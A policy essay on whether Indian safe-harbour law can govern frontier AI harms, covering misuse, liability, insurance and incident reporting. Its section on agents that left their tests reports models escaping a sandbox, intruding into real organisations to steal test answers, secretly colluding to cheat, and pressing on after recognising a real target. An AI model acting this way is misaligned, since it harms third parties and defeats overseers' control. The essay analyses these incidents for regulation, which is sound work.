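| Harm and case | Third party's content? | Notice before the harm? | Anything to remove? | Cheapest preventer | Effect of losing immunity |
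|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful images or text: Grok's pictures on X | Partly: the user's photograph and request | Too late for the first viewers, in time for many others | The post | Developer for making the picture, platform for its spread | Real if the developer's group owns a platform |
| Help with cyberattacks: criminals' use of Claude | Only the attacker's instructions | Rarely | The attacker's account, but not the stolen data | Developer, and victims through basic security | Very little |
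| Dangerous technical findings: weaknesses in cryptography | No | No, since only the finder knows | No | Developer | None |
| Agents outside their tests: intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | No | No | Almost nothing | Developer and its testing contractor | None |
| Misuse of open-weight models: attacks using downloaded models | Yes for the download site, no for the developer | Possibly, before the file spreads | The hosted file, but not the copies | Developer, before release | Very little |

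### Harm that grows with an audience

Grok's pictures of undressed women come closest to what Parliament had in mind when it wrote section 79. Each new viewer adds to the victim's injury, so removing a picture can still limit the harm even after many people have seen it. Removal can also limit the harm from the false accusation about Dr Rao if Bina copies the chatbot's answer onto a forum.

Even here, the cheapest way for xAI to prevent the pictures would have been to test Grok's image tool and add a filter before releasing it to the public. The threat to safe harbour mattered to xAI only because of its connection to X.

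In the other four cases, the damage does not depend on an audience. Most of it is immediate or irreversible, so deleting content a few hours later achieves little.

### Help with cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected state spies, criminals and activists used Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one operation, thieves went from first access to a software company's systems to bulk theft of its data within hours. In another, they needed about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of the victim's cloud systems. India gives intermediaries the same three hours to obey a removal notice, but the clock starts only after somebody has discovered the problem and persuaded a court or an official to act. (Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so the pace may not be typical.)

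The attackers picked the victims and gave the instructions, while Claude wrote code and carried out many of the steps. Victims can seldom warn the developer, because the traces on their networks may not show which company's model the attacker used. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in each case. Like a takedown, a ban stops the user from doing more through the same account, but it does not recover stolen records. One attacker worked for about three weeks with a stolen access key.

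A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and hold back dangerous abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planned at first to give only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities. Potential victims can also do much to protect themselves. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found nothing new in the weaknesses that recent AI-assisted attackers had exploited.

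The threat of losing safe harbour gives the developer very little extra reason to take these precautions. A hospital whose patient records were stolen would complain about the help the model gave the thief, not about anything the developer hosted.

### Dangerous technical findings

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

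Safe-harbour law has no role here. No user supplied the findings, and nobody outside the companies knew about them to give notice. Removal would not help either, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and others who look hard enough may find them. The lasting remedy is for everyone to change to newer encryption standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do in their own systems by mid-2027. Until then, the companies that made the discovery can reduce the risk most easily by guarding the findings.

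If one of their employees had posted the details online, a host could have deleted the post. But publishing a mathematical result is lawful in most countries, so a court might have had no grounds to order the post's removal, and attackers would still have had their copies.

The case also complicates the American idea of making developers publish their test results. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so a developer needs a way to report them to a government in confidence. Publication can be safe in other cases. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

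### Agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the breach.

OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside it and used the flaw to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke into its systems to copy them.

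Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but the company later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that models under test were colluding to cheat and swapping notes on a secret message board.

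OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three intrusions into other organisations, the earliest in April, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Claude had been told that they were not connected, and it attacked real organisations while looking for fictional targets.

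In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. It carried on after identifying the company as real, whereas a newer model stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

In the other intrusion, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, which was close to a takedown and faster than any deadline in India's rules. In that hour, 15 computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. As the host, PyPI would have a good claim to safe harbour for the package, but Anthropic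 would not, because it was in the position of the user who uploaded it.

Prevention would have taken little effort by comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped. The problem also occurs outside the companies' own tests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation found that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

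### Why a test leaves intermediary law nothing to act on

An intermediary handles a record "on behalf of another person", but an internal test usually involves no other person, since the developer writes the task, runs the model and reads the result. The model produces logs and a series of commands rather than a post, and the harm is what those commands do to someone else's computers.

In such a test, the developer is not running a platform for the public. The duty to remove material under section 79(3)(b) also applies only to computers that the intermediary controls, and Hugging Face's servers did not belong to OpenAI. A court could order OpenAI to delete data its models had copied, but that would be an ordinary remedy against a wrongdoer.

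The same is true when a company uses an unreleased model internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. MeitY could not threaten the developer's safe harbour for that model, because the model has no users whose content the exemption could cover.

Section 43 of the IT Act is a better starting point. It makes a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission liable to compensate anyone affected, whether or not that person is an intermediary. A victim would still have to persuade a court that the developer gained access when its agent did. Section 11's rule on messages from automatic systems might help by analogy. But compensation comes only after an intrusion, and a victim that never notices one will not sue. When Anthropic published its account, the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

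### Copies that nobody can recall

Attackers who use open-weight models do not need an account that a developer could ban. Martin quotes the British agency as saying that attack software has become cheap to run when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

A website that distributes the weights could delete the file on notice, but the case of ARTEX, an open-source attack tool, suggests that this might achieve little. ARTEX is not a model, but its users can copy it just as freely. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. A count that ran until late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the takedown. The takedown therefore did not stop the tool from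 spreading, although there might have been more panels without it, and security researchers run some of those counted.

Misuse is therefore easiest to prevent before publication, when the developer can test how the model behaves with its safety training removed. After publication, victims may not find the attacker. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the FBI announced no arrests and named no culprits when it warned of AI-enabled attacks on 5 December. When victims cannot find the attacker, the developer is the obvious party to sue, and no safe harbour protects it.

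### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

If immunity is irrelevant to most of these harms, ordinary liability might still make developers careful. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for making liability the main tool of AI regulation. A firm that expects to pay for breaking the law has to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. The paper proposes dividing liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm originated. Liability is an attractive alternative to detailed advance rules when a lending model treats some applicants unfairly, because the firm can compensate them and has to improve the model to avoid paying again.

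It works less well for a disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $100 billion of damage. The victims cannot collect more than the firm has, so:

expected harm = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

expected liability = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". For example, a precaution might cost $300 million a year and halve the risk. If it reduces the expected harm to society by $500 million a year, it is worth buying. But if it reduces the firm's own expected liability by only $50 million a year, a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

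The gap widens if victims may never trace the harm to the developer, although Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in. If victims have a 50% chance of tracing it, expected liability drops to $50 million a year, and the precaution saves the firm only $25 million.

Removing an immunity cannot close this gap. If safe harbour had covered the disaster, removing it would raise the firm's expected liability from zero to $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Safe harbour probably never covered most frontier risks, so the threat of losing it would not change the firm's expected liability for them.

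The example leaves out the fear of prison or disgrace, which may matter more to managers than damages do. The largest developers are also worth far more than $10 billion, so liability should influence them more. But their market value would probably collapse after a disaster on this scale, before most victims had been paid.

### What insurance, testing and reporting would add

Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. If it halved the premium for firms that took the $300 million precaution, the firm would save $500 million and so have reason to take it. However, few insurers would want to cover one customer for $100 billion. With $20 billion of cover, the insurer and the firm could together pay $30 billion, and halving the risk would save them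 $150 million a year, still less than the precaution costs. The cover would have to reach $50 billion for the savings to match that cost. The insurer would also need some way to judge the risk without decades of past claims to learn from.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way to make developers pay for the risk. When a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the greater risk it took. Hugging Face's case might qualify. A developer would pay while it was still solvent, but a judge would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened.

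Testing before release makes harm less likely, so its value does not depend on what the firm can afford to pay. A regulator could require the $300 million precaution. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better where firms cannot pay in full for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better where firms understand their risks better than a regulator does. All of these conditions seem to hold for frontier developers, which is a good reason to use both.

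Testing can itself be dangerous, as the summer's intrusions showed. A law that requires developers to test models for hacking ability should also require them to secure the test environment. Anthropic similarly thinks that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system on which its models run.

The best evidence for incident reporting is how Anthropic's intrusions were discovered. OpenAI announced its own on 21 July. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, identified all three of its intrusions the next day and told the victims on 27 July. OpenAI's disclosure thus led to the discovery of Anthropic's accidents, one of which was about three months old. Both companies published voluntarily, but a firm with more to hide might not have.

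A reporting rule needs careful wording to capture such events. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But they would have to report only certain serious events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have had to report theirs. The draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure, which may explain the gap.

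### The best case for intermediary law

India has no AI statute, but it already has the IT Rules for intermediaries. MeitY can amend them in months, whereas Parliament might take years to pass a new law. This is a good reason to use the rules for posts, fake images and hosted files, but not to stretch them to cover stolen weights or escaped agents. Kretschmer and colleagues describe how lawmakers since the 1990s, wanting new digital services to grow, chose to make them liable only once an actual breach had occurred, not for failing to anticipate harm. Frontier risks need to be anticipated. A developer that disputes its status as an intermediary could also tie up the ministry in court for longer than it would take to pass a new law.

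Speed is a stronger argument for safe-harbour law, which can require a company to act within two or three hours of a notice. Few other legal duties do. This is valuable for intimate images, and nothing in an AI law would replace it. But it is too slow for an agent, and too late, because the deadline runs from a notice. According to Axios, the agent that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions in one weekend.

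The approach also gives India some power over foreign companies, as MeitY's dealings with X over Grok showed. But that power is limited to companies that own a large platform or sell to one. A foreign laboratory that publishes open weights, or is still testing its model at home, needs nothing that MeitY could threaten to take away.

Safe-harbour law fits deployers better than developers. A company that runs a health website with a chatbot often stores what its patients upload, can suspend abusive accounts and knows what its service is for. Rules on complaints, removal and cooperation with courts suit that part of its work, though the liability exemption probably does not cover the chatbot's own advice. The company can add filters or change supplier, but it cannot properly test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, because only the developer has the staff and access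 to do so.

Perhaps the most appealing argument for safe harbour is that it requires no licence. A company can launch a service without asking an official, and the law deals with particular wrongs as they appear. This is the right approach for most AI products. But India's record weakens the claim that intermediary law avoids licensing, because MeitY put its 2024 permission clause in an advisory about intermediaries' due diligence. A government can also pressure a company informally by threatening to withdraw its immunity, without the criteria or right of appeal that a proper licensing law would provide.

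### Approval powers and lawful speech

Any proposal to require official approval for the most dangerous models has to account for how officials could misuse that power. A ministry that disliked a chatbot's political answers could keep finding fault with its safety tests until the developer trained it to answer less freely.

A power to approve models before release is more dangerous to speech than a power to order posts removed, even if officials use it less often. Officials can abuse either power, but when they order a post removed, its author can complain to a court and a journalist can report what it said. If a developer quietly changes a model before release to please an official, outsiders don't know what the model would otherwise have answered. This hidden censorship could also affect every user at once.

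The danger is smaller if the law confines approval to abilities that testers can measure without judging opinions. They can test whether a model can break into a practice network without considering what it says about the government. They can test for help with biological weapons in the same way, although the details have to stay confidential. Manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice, is much harder to separate from politics, because any realistic test of persuasion will involve arguments that people are entitled to make. A legislature would do better to require developers to give independent researchers data on manipulation than to let an official block a model over it.

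Scientific speech needs protection as well. A government may want a weakness in encryption kept secret to protect its citizens or to let its spies use it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose about their December findings and when. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A power to delay the release of a model should therefore not include a power to suppress a research paper. If a government needs a finding kept secret while companies repair their systems, it should have to persuade a judge, and the order should expire on a fixed date.
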